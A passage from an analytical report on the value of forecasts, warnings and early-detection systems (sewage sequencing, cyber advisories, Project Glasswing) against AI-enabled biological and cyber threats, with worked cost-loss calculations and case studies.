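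The largest gap in the table is between the quartiles. The safeguards could be worth $40 million or $8 billion a year, depending on which forecaster a ministry asked, and no plausible trial result would shift the median that far. A ministry that uses only the median also ignores the people who think the risk is high, even though a small chance that they are right can account for most of the expected deaths. McCaslin and colleagues used the ordinary average in their study of extinction for a similar reason, because an apparent outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. Finding out why the estimates differ so much could be worth more than another trial.

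### Does forecasting earn its funding?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* appeared in spring 2026 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers who try to find where money does the most good. It was written by someone who had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold. The post says that the movement has spent close to $100 million on forecasting, mostly on platforms, tools and research, and that donors should by now be able to point to decisions that were clearly better as a result, as they can point to families with malaria nets or hens out of cages. According to the post, there are no such decisions. It argues that supporters started with a tool and went looking for problems, and that they keep going because forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

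The post overstated the grant funding of the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. A representative replied that the group had not received millions of dollars in grants and had earned most of its income from clients, and the author accepted the correction.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the Institute had influenced AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and advised senior American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. One public example came from the 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years. This partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better tests. The chief executive argued that governments and donors are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so a tiny fraction of that is a reasonable price for a clearer view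 of the risks. But the reply acknowledged that typical experts and superforecasters had been disappointingly inaccurate about AI progress, and that forecasting research had been far less influential than the chief executive had hoped.

A superforecaster employed by the charity Founders Pledge took a middle position, arguing that no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, so donors should stop paying for small gains in precision. The two-threat example supports this, since those two points are worth at most 1.8 units out of an expected loss of 40, even if they move the planner across the threshold. The same person thought that the main benefit of forecasting comes from the work behind the number, such as choosing good questions and finding out exactly where colleagues disagree. If so, accuracy scores and the calculations above leave out most of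 what an institution gains.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its fund for advanced AI. A commenter on the post about the closure put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, and thought the change would make forecasting grants more useful because they would probably have to meet the same standards as other projects on the same subject. That is a sensible test, because people who fund biosecurity or AI policy are better placed to know which decisions a forecast could change.

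The dispute is largely about how to treat small chances of a large benefit. In the calculation above, a perfect test was worth $1.3 billion a year to a planner who could buy safeguards for $5 billion. A year's funding of $15.9 million would pay for itself if it had just over a 1% chance of producing such a test and persuading somebody to act on it. In the discussion under the post, its author distrusts such arguments because people are very bad at estimating small percentages. The objection is strong here because the calculation uses forecasters' estimates of the risks, so anyone who doubts their judgement has little reason to accept the value it gives for forecasting.

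An economist in the same discussion is planning a randomised trial that, if it takes place, could give better evidence on whether receiving a forecast changes people's decisions. Outsiders would still find it hard to judge the Institute's confidential work.

### Pricing scenarios as insurers do

The surveys cover risks that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that with the most advanced AI, listing the risks is the harder problem, because some of the worst possible events have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They want one team to write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost. An agency would publish each story with its estimates, and then the process would repeat.

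Terrorism insurance already provides a model for this. In 2024, an American government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but the scenario was specific enough that an insurer could look up which buildings it covered in the affected area and add up the claims.

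In a simplified calculation, the expected yearly loss from a category of catastrophe is the expected number of events per year times the average loss per event. If underwriters think AI-assisted attacks on power grids will happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion each time, the expected loss is $200 million a year, which a planner can compare directly with the cost of a defence. The stories can also show where a defence would work, because Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include the points at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and then gets into a laboratory to make it. Better control of laboratory access would be a fairly broad defence, because it would interrupt the plot whatever chemical the AI had suggested.

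In the Atlanta exercise, though, insurers mainly estimated how much they would lose, using policies and maps. They weren't given a method for estimating how likely the attack was, and for AI that is harder than estimating the loss. Adding details such as a date or a street corner makes the loss easier to estimate but lowers the probability of that exact event. Underwriters would therefore have to judge a whole class of similar events, and for AI they have no claims history to draw on. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove this kind of uncertainty.

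Threat C, which the planner in the two-threat example left off the list and which only clean air works against, shows how such a process could help or hurt. If C has a 20% chance, a planner who hasn't thought of it follows the 80% accurate forecast and loses 42.4 on average. A story that revealed C would lead the planner to harden and lose 40, which is 2.4 less. But if C's chance is really 10% and a vivid story persuades the planner that it is 20%, the planner hardens and loses 40, when following the forecast would have lost 35.2 on average. The mistake adds 4.8 to the loss, twice what the discovery saved. This is a good reason to have one group write the stories and a separate group judge their likelihood, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend.

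## Why do warnings so often fail to produce defences?

Planners often fail to act on useful forecasts, though the calculations so far assume that they do. The failure of warnings to produce defensive action in time is called the *warning-response gap*. Historians of intelligence and conflict prevention researchers have studied it for over sixty years, mostly by asking why governments that had evidence of a coming attack did so little about it.

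### Warnings before wars

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of why warnings fail. In 1941 American code-breakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington expected war. But the clues that pointed to Hawaii arrived among many others that pointed to South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the relevant clues *signals* and the rest *noise*. Signals are much easier to pick out after an attack than before it. Collecting more information may not help, because it usually brings in more of both.

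Richard Betts put more of the blame on political leaders. In *Surprise Attack* (1982) he argued that the victims of sudden attacks had usually had some warning but lost time doubting it, consulting about it, or worrying that mobilising would provoke the enemy. False alarms make this worse. In spring 1973 Israel mobilised at considerable cost against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and its leaders hesitated that October, when Egypt did attack.

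*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (Alexander George and Jane Holl, 1997) applies the idea to preventing wars. The earliest warnings tend to be the most ambiguous, and leaders have a motive to ignore them, because accepting a warning can mean making an expensive and unpopular decision. Better warnings therefore don't produce better responses by themselves. *Warning about War* (Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, 2020) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends on who gives it, whether the audience trusts that person, and what else the audience has to deal with at the time.

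Hindsight distorts research on failed warnings. Anyone who starts from a catastrophe can nearly always find somebody who warned of it, and few people count the warnings of catastrophes that never came. Ignoring a warning can be the right decision. The two-threat planner, for example, was right to harden no matter which threat the 55% accurate forecast pointed to. The gap between warning and defence consists only of warnings that justified a change of plan but didn't lead to one.

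### Six stages between a warning and a defence

A warning protects people only if it gets through all of these stages:

1. Received: it reaches somebody who could do something about it.
2. Believed: that person thinks it is probably right.
3. Ranked: they put it above other demands on their time and budget.
4. Decided on: someone with the authority chooses a defence.
5. Paid for: the money arrives.
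6. Built: the defence works before the threat comes.

In the two-threat example, the 80% accurate forecast is worth 12 to a planner who always follows it. If the planner might not follow it, and would then harden as before, its value is 12 multiplied by the probability that it passes all six stages. Suppose the forecast is certain to reach the planner, and each of the other five stages succeeds independently with the same probability.

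| Chance of success at each of the five stages | Chance that the forecast leads to a working defence | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12 |
| 95% | 77% | 9.3 |
| 90% | 59% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 33% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.4 |

The better air filters cost the same as the forecast and gain 10. They are the better purchase unless the forecast has more than an 83% chance of leading to a working defence. That requires about a 96% chance of success at each stage, which few organisations achieve.

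This comparison is a little unfair to forecasts, since somebody also has to choose the filters, pay for them and install them. If each of those three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the filters are worth 5.1 instead of 10, and the forecast is still worth 3.9. Both purchases go through these stages, so the comparison depends on whether the planner believes the forecast and ranks it high enough. The assumption that the stages are independent is also doubtful. A warning may pass every stage if it concerns something a minister already cares about, and fail them all otherwise. If 80% of warnings passed every stage, the forecast would be worth 9.6.

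Failure at the last stage differs from failure at earlier stages because the planner has already spent the money. Suppose the planner follows the forecast and orders the vaccine instead of clean air, and one time in five the vaccine isn't ready when the pathogen arrives. The expected loss is 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 100 = 42.4, which is worse than the 40 from ignoring the forecast and hardening. A planner who doubts that their organisation can deliver a tailored defence on time therefore has a good reason not to act on the warning.

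### A famine and a flood

In August 2010 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, funded by the US government, warned that a La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, was likely to bring poor rains to East Africa. The rains failed that autumn and again the next spring, and the warnings became more urgent. Donors greatly increased their funding only after the United Nations declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warning. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) later estimated that about 258,000 more people than normal died between October 2010 and April 2012, over half of them children under five. According to the UN, about half of the victims died before the declaration.

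Donors received the warnings, and forecasters had good evidence for them. Rob Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, blames governments' incentives. Officials get little credit for preventing a famine, but one who pays early for a famine that doesn't happen may have to defend the waste. This risk was severe in Somalia, where the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled several aid organisations, and where American counter-terrorism law threatened agencies whose aid ended up in al-Shabaab's hands. Earlier money might therefore not have reached the people who needed it, so the eleven months overstate how much time better decisions could have saved.

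In Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations removed most of the stages between warning and response in advance. Its emergency fund had agreed to release about $5 million if forecasts for the Jamuna river passed a set level. Agencies would get ready at a first trigger, about ten days before a flood, and the fund would release the money at a second, about five days before. When the forecasts passed both in July, the World Food Programme sent around 23,000 poor households about $53 each by mobile phone before the flood peaked.

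Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Households that got the money were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were eating better and had lost fewer of their belongings. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also compared early money with no money, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from acting on the forecast and how much from the cash itself.

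Both features that made this scheme easy to run are rare with AI threats. There is a long record of river levels from which to set a trigger, and a false alarm wastes little money because $53 helps a poor family whether or not the river rises. A ministry that buys the wrong vaccine because of a false alarm wastes nearly everything it spent.

### Does it help to repeat the same advice?

Officials have issued many cyber security warnings about AI with much the same advice. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies told company leaders that AI would transform attack and defence within months, not years, and that the five actions they recommended "are not new, but are now urgent". On 1 December, after two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's Zero Energy network, Peter Haigh of the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's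 offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and said the same of the actions he recommended. The next table compares the two lists, with the December advice as reported by Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine.

| Subject | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Limit access and outside connections | Take services off the internet unless they need it, and record who owns each one that stays |
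| Updates | Speed them up | Fix flaws within hours, not days |
| Old systems | Address them | Replace them or take them offline, and assume until then that intruders may already be inside |
| Logins | Strong authentication, regular reviews of permissions | Passkeys where possible, and extra protection for administrators' accounts |
| Incidents | Test response plans, train staff | Watch for intruders continuously, plan to isolate systems, keep tested backups |

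The December list is more useful because a board can check whether its company has followed it. It is hard to tell whether a company has "sped up" its updates, but an auditor can find out whether it fixes flaws within hours.

A warning that leaves the best choice unchanged is worth nothing to a planner who is already making that choice, but many organisations aren't, and a repeated warning may persuade them to. In the two-threat example, a planner with no defence loses 100 and one who hardens loses 40. A warning that raises an undefended planner's chance of hardening by two percentage points is therefore worth 1.2. One that raises it by 20 points is worth 12, as much as the 80% accurate forecast is worth to a planner who always follows it. A national agency speaks to many thousands of organisations at once, so even a small effect could easily repay the cost of a speech.

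Warnings may have had some effect. According to techUK's summary of the NCSC's annual review for 2026, enrolment in the agency's Early Warning service, which tells organisations about suspicious activity on their networks, rose by 52%, and certifications under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20%. It is unclear how much of this the warnings caused, since the 2025 attacks on Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover gave companies other reasons to act. An organisation can also enrol in Early Warning, which is free, without upgrading its old servers.

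In his first major speech, in December 2024, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne urged organisations to follow the agency's advice and described a widening gap between the risks and the country's ability to handle them (NCSC, *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"*). Eighteen months later, he was still seeing "far too many significant incidents" that happened because the basics were missing, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). In November 2026, he told leaders that when shops are empty and firms have gone under, they might have to explain that they "saw the warning signs, understood the risks and still didn't make the right choices", as Professional Security reports.

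If Horne has described them correctly, these leaders have received the warnings and believed them. The failure comes later, when they set priorities, make decisions and allocate money, and another warning about the threat can't do much at that stage. A security firm's comment in Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* (2026) similarly says that boards have accepted the threat but investment has not kept pace. The firm has a commercial interest in saying so, but the same pattern appears in defence, where nobody disputes that the warning was received. In Robertson (2026), *Lord Robertson speech 14th April 2026*, the former NATO secretary-general recalls that the British government endorsed a review warning of a direct military threat and that the prime minister repeated the point in Munich, but says the money to rearm was missing.

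A warning that comes with money may therefore achieve more than a stronger warning. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the government launched the November review together with a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of a new Cyber Essentials certificate for small firms. If a certificate cost £400, the fund would pay for the discount on 8,000 of them, which is useful but would reach only a tiny share of the country's small businesses.

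Repeated warnings can also lose credibility before the threat arrives. The rise in attacks that the NCSC later described began only in September, so all summer the Five Eyes leaders looked wrong and a board that had ignored them looked sensible. Forecasters can also look wrong because people acted on their warnings. The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 gave a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. If every operator had acted on that warning, the danger would not have appeared, and some of them would have concluded that the NCSC had exaggerated.

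### Mythos Preview and the first fifty defenders

One warning about AI did lead to action within weeks. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at discovering flaws in widely used software. It held the model back from general release and, on 7 April 2026, started Project Glasswing, giving early access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. Anthropic limited access because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

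The early stages were quick because one company ran the test, believed the result and had the authority to decide, whereas the later stages depended on thousands of other people.

In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 400 of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older model on an earlier version. Outsiders can't tell how many flaws the partners fixed altogether, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it.

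Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects itself and publishes running totals. The May figures come from Anthropic's own update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
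|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported and not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Reports mostly stall after the warning has got through, since maintainers had acknowledged 71% of them. Anthropic had said in May that several maintainers were short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had predicted this problem in October 2025. According to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he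 thought the most underrated threat was AI revealing the true number of flaws and "us simply not having the capacity" to sort and respond to them.

Sources disagree about how badly the project has gone. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since September against nearly 12,000 new candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, also uses 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is probably the better measure of work done. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. He runs a smaller search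 service himself.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 numbered flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The figure is hard to interpret because attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. The number should be low whether the project got flaws fixed before attackers discovered them or only found flaws that attackers didn't want.

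The more serious criticism concerns the quality of the reports. External security firms checked 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2% to be real flaws, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Of 34 such reports, the curl project, whose data-transfer tool runs on billions of devices, rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. If nearly every report is rated urgent, the ratings don't help volunteers choose which to read first, and they have to rank the reports themselves in the little time they have.

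Companies that repaired their own software did much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used another Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. The people warned at these companies owned the code, could decide to change it and were paid to do so. An open-source maintainer may have only the right to change the code.

A published fix protects users only once they install it. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, quoted in TechTarget, expects attackers to use each new fix as a blueprint for attacking everyone who hasn't installed it. So the head start may have made diligent organisations safer and slow ones less safe. It was also short. One estimate is that open-weight models lag the leading ones by four to six months, so anyone might have been able to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and October 2026,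 when most of the reported flaws were still open.

### Committing in advance

People who study the gap between warnings and defences mostly recommend making decisions before the warning arrives. An organisation can agree what it will do if a certain event happens, set the money aside, and name the person who will give the order. Bangladesh had done all three, at least in outline.

Setting money aside can be worth more than improving a forecast. Suppose four of the five stages succeed 90% of the time, but funding comes through only 30% of the time. The 80% accurate forecast is then worth 2.4. Raising its accuracy to 90% adds 1.8, while raising the chance of funding to 90% adds 4.7. A reserve fund would do little in an organisation where the main problem is that nobody believes the forecasters.

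Naming a person matters most where responsibility is spread across many people. The NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro. Each notice helps only if somebody at the organisation has the job of reading it and the power to disconnect a server. Recording who owns each exposed system, as Haigh advises, settles who that is before a notice arrives.

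Commitments can also bind the planner to act on a trigger that later evidence may have weakened. Suppose the two-threat planner has promised to buy the vaccine against A as soon as the team forecasts A, and new intelligence then brings the probability back down to 60%. Keeping the promise gives an expected loss of 46, compared with 40 from hardening. Automatic action therefore suits defences that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as restricting logins for a week. For an expensive tailored defence, it makes more sense to commit to a meeting by a certain date, with the money reserved and someone there who can spend it.

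The main weakness of a commitment is that whoever makes it can usually withdraw it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but the same argument applied when the company made the pledge. An outside planner who had counted on the pause as part of the country's defences would have lost it just as the models were becoming more dangerous.

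Anthropic held back Mythos Preview less than two months later, so a company may act cautiously without a pledge. It may also drop a pledge when keeping it becomes expensive, and planners can include that risk in their estimates. If a rule made in advance removed every stage except building the defence, and that stage succeeded 80% of the time with hardening as a fallback, the forecast would be worth 9.6 instead of 3.9. With a one in four chance that somebody cancels the rule when it is needed, the forecast would be worth 7.2, so the filters, which gain 10, would still be the better purchase.

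Commitments are harder to withdraw when someone else holds the money or can enforce the promise. In Bangladesh, the United Nations held the funds and a river forecast triggered their release, so no official had to accept the blame for a false alarm. A hospital group could get some of this effect by signing a contract now for a supplier to replace its old servers on a fixed date, with a penalty for cancelling. Legal duties are stronger still, and the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation to new sectors, though Parliament can also amend laws.

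## When does early detection both inform and defend?

The warnings in the previous section concerned events that had not happened yet, so officials could doubt them or delay acting on them. *Early-detection infrastructure* consists of standing systems that detect an attack, outbreak or incident soon after it starts, such as a laboratory that tests sewage every week or a service that tells companies about intruders on their networks.

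Early detection lets a response start sooner, which reduces the harm from a threat that has already begun. It also provides evidence about which threats are real, which helps a planner decide what to buy next. A forecast can help only by changing what the planner buys, so it has to point to the right threat, whereas a faster response helps even against threats that nobody predicted.

### What an earlier start is worth

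Suppose an outbreak doubles every four days. In 12 days it doubles three times, so a response that starts 12 days earlier faces an eighth as many infections, for example 1,000 instead of 8,000. In general, if the response starts t days earlier and the outbreak doubles every d days:

Infections at the earlier start ÷ infections at the later start = 1 ÷ 2^(t/d)

The same 12 days would cut infections to a sixty-fourth if they doubled every two days, but only to about three quarters if they doubled every 30 days.

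The planner gets the full benefit of early detection only if the response stops the outbreak from growing. If the response only slows growth, so that infections double every eight days, starting earlier leaves about 35% as many infections on any later date as there would otherwise have been. Detection prevents no infections if nobody responds.

The two-threat example shows why this benefit doesn't depend on the forecast. Suppose that a detection system costs £5 million, the same as the forecast or the better air filters, and that the earlier response it allows cuts whatever loss remains by a quarter.

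| Planner's situation | Expected loss with neither | With better filters | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardens | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Follows the 80% accurate forecast | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Hardens, with a 10% chance of a threat that clean air can't stop | 46 | 37 | 34.5 |

Early detection and better filters are equally good for a planner who hardens against A and B. Detection is better for a planner who follows the forecast, because 20 of the 28 units of loss come from the one case in five in which that planner has bought the wrong vaccine. Better filters do little for this planner, who buys a vaccine instead of clean air unless the filters improve enough to change that choice. Detection is also better if the list of threats may be incomplete.

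This assumes the detection system notices any pathogen. A test that finds only pathogen A helps only if A comes, so the hardened planner gains 6 from it instead of 10. Choosing what to test for also requires the same forecast as before.

### Finding a pathogen nobody was looking for

Most disease surveillance uses tests of this narrow kind. The usual laboratory method, PCR, relies on small probes that bind only to the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance. *Metagenomic sequencing* avoids the choice. As the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explains, it works roughly like this:

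1. Staff collect a sample, such as sewage or swabs from many people's noses.
2. The laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in the sample into short fragments and reads the sequence of each one. The results are called *reads*.
3. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms.
4. Analysts study any that look new or suspicious.

SecureBio runs one of the largest efforts of this kind, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Among other things, its software looks for *chimeras*, reads in which one part matches a known virus and the rest comes from somewhere else, which can be a sign of engineering. The group says one of the threats that worry it most is a "stealth" pathogen, such as one that resembles HIV but spreads faster. Such a virus could infect a great many people before enough of them fell ill for doctors to notice.

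The sampling is untargeted, but the analysis still depends partly on what scientists already know. A read that matches no known organism is hard to interpret, because sewage is full of harmless, uncatalogued microbes. Tanja Stadler's group at ETH Zurich is building tools to identify every virus in a sewage sample, including unnamed strains. She told Euronews that the tools could be ready in two to six years if the funding lasts, according to Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige*.

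A detailed sequence can also explain an alarm. In November 2025 SecureBio's network found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus differed from the strains in circulation and from the American vaccine, but it exactly matched a vaccine used abroad. It probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller. A PCR test that detected mumps without identifying the strain might have started a search for an outbreak.

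### How many people must be infected first?

Very little of the genetic material in sewage comes from any one human virus. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from sewage studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. They estimated that when 1% of the population catches SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus accounts for between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 2.6 billion sequencing reads, depending on the study. A laboratory would need between 430 million and 260 billion reads to collect 100 from the virus, the number they treat as a detection.

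The next table shows the lowest and highest estimates of the yearly cost at one site, taken from three American studies that sampled sewage in California and Ohio.

| Virus and share of people infected by the time of detection | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus-like, 1% | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus-like, 0.01% | $141,000 | $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, 1% | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
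| SARS-CoV-2-like, 0.01% | $1.98 million | Over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, 0.01%, with enrichment (two studies) | $69,100 | $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces. Detecting either virus at 0.01% instead of 1% means finding it when there are a hundredth as many infections, about 27 days earlier if the outbreak doubles every four days. The wide ranges probably reflect differences between sewers and laboratory methods, so a planner can't know what the earlier detection will cost at a new site without a trial there.

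The last row uses *enrichment*, in which the laboratory picks out the genetic material of about 40 chosen respiratory viruses before sequencing. It cut the cost of finding SARS-CoV-2 early by a factor of more than 20. But Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make the system worse at finding unknown pathogens. Enrichment is in effect a tailored defence, and the planner has to guess which viruses to include.

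The Nucleic Acid Observatory's early sequencing could detect gastrointestinal viruses with high sensitivity, but the group needed far more sequencing to detect other viruses usefully. With a $3 million grant, it planned three large sequencing runs a week for a year. It said sequencing this deeply had become practical because the price had fallen to under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what it had estimated two years earlier.

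Later results suggest that the network can sometimes find other viruses very early. SecureBio reported in March 2026 that its network had found a single measles case among more than a million people. It acknowledged that this doesn't show how sensitive the network is, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed. Blind tests, in which somebody secretly adds engineered DNA to sewage, could help. When a reader asked whether the group had tried this, a staff member replied that they would like to run such tests, starting with artificial sequences added to the data by computer.

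Speed matters as well as sensitivity. The network's fastest result so far reached a local health partner seven days after sampling. An outbreak that doubles every four days more than triples in that time. SecureBio sees a way to cut the delay to three days with heavy investment, which in such an outbreak would halve the number of infections at the start of the response.

SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* suggests that pooled nasal swabs could detect respiratory viruses earlier than sewage testing for the same money, because infected people carry much more of the virus in their noses. SecureBio has collected more than 16,000 swabs in Boston and found over a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. But a swab programme has to recruit people one by one, whereas sewage testing can cover a whole city.

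### What national coverage would cost

The Institute for Progress proposes an American system costing up to $100 million a year, of which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would spend $80 million:

| Part of the system | Yearly cost | Estimated share of travellers infected before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | 0.015% |
| Sewage from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | 0.04% |
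| Patients' respiratory samples that tested negative for known pathogens | $26 million | No figure given |

The shares may be optimistic, because they come from simulations and the Institute is arguing for the system. The case for aircraft has some experimental support from a preliminary study with the CDC, in which SecureBio found that human viruses made up a much larger fraction of the genetic material in aircraft sewage than in city sewage. McLaren (2026) notes in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend less on whom the samples come from than on how much other microbes hide the virus.

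A $100 million early-detection system would pay for itself by preventing about 3% of the expected loss from large human-caused epidemics. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. At $12 million a death, the expected loss is at least $3.6 billion a year. Some of those deaths would occur outside the United States, but the estimate also leaves out the system's benefit against natural outbreaks.

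Existing programmes are much smaller. In September 2026 the UK Health Security Agency announced PRISM, which will look for known and unknown pathogens in sewage from hospitals and busy places such as transport hubs. It has £3 million over two years to build an England-wide system. By Grimm and colleagues' lowest estimate, a year of that funding would pay for roughly one site able to detect a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 0.01% without enrichment, though sequencing prices have been falling. During development, the programme tracked norovirus, one of the easier viruses to find in sewage.

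Sweden expects to spend 4 to 5 million kronor a year, less than half a krona per resident, to monitor sewage from 43% of its population. The weekly tests cover only selected viruses, mainly those that cause Covid-19 and influenza. Sweden has also stored samples since 2023. These can't provide the first warning of a new threat, but once another country identifies one, they give Swedish scientists a cheap way to check when it reached Sweden.

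Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* that the United States has several valuable genomic surveillance programmes but no national strategy, and that uncertain funding makes it hard to keep staff and equipment. A funding gap does more harm to detection than to most defences. For example, a stockpile of masks remains usable after a year without funding, but a sequencing programme that stops for a year misses any pathogen that arrives in that time.

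The advantage over ordinary doctors also varies with the disease. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) simulated an outbreak of the original SARS-CoV-2 in a deployed military population. Environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by wearable sensors that pick up changes in the body, then checks on people with symptoms. The lead shrank when the disease spread fast or made most infected people ill, presumably because sick patients soon revealed the outbreak anyway. Suppose a faster disease, with infections doubling every two days, cuts the lead from 12 days to four. Starting four days earlier still means a quarter as many infections, because a faster disease grows more each day.

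### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 unusual events, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real threat. It catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It therefore catches 99 of the 100 real threats and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%.

Catching every real threat would barely help, since only 100 of 1,099 alarms would be real, which is still 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 50%. Running a second, equally accurate check on each alarm would instead raise it to 91%, but would miss one more threat. The second check has to be independent of the first. If the sample is contaminated, sequencing it again will give the same wrong answer, so the laboratory needs a fresh sample or tests on patients.

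Under the cost-loss model, a 9% chance justifies any measure that costs less than 9% of the loss it would prevent. Collecting more samples and calling local hospitals meet that test, but closing an airport probably doesn't and should wait for the second check.

Someone also has to review the alarms. As SecureBio processed more reads, the small fraction its software flagged threatened to overwhelm its expert reviewers. It now gives the flagged reads to leading AI models, which settle the clear-cut cases and have cut the human workload by about 80%. The lighter workload is worthwhile only if the models rarely dismiss a real threat, and SecureBio's update doesn't report how often they do.

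The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI scan flags a possible new pathogen within 24 hours, and officials then have to work out whether it is contamination, who has the authority to act and what to tell the public. Detection shortens only the time before a warning, and the later stages are still needed to turn that warning into a defence.

### Early warning for computer networks

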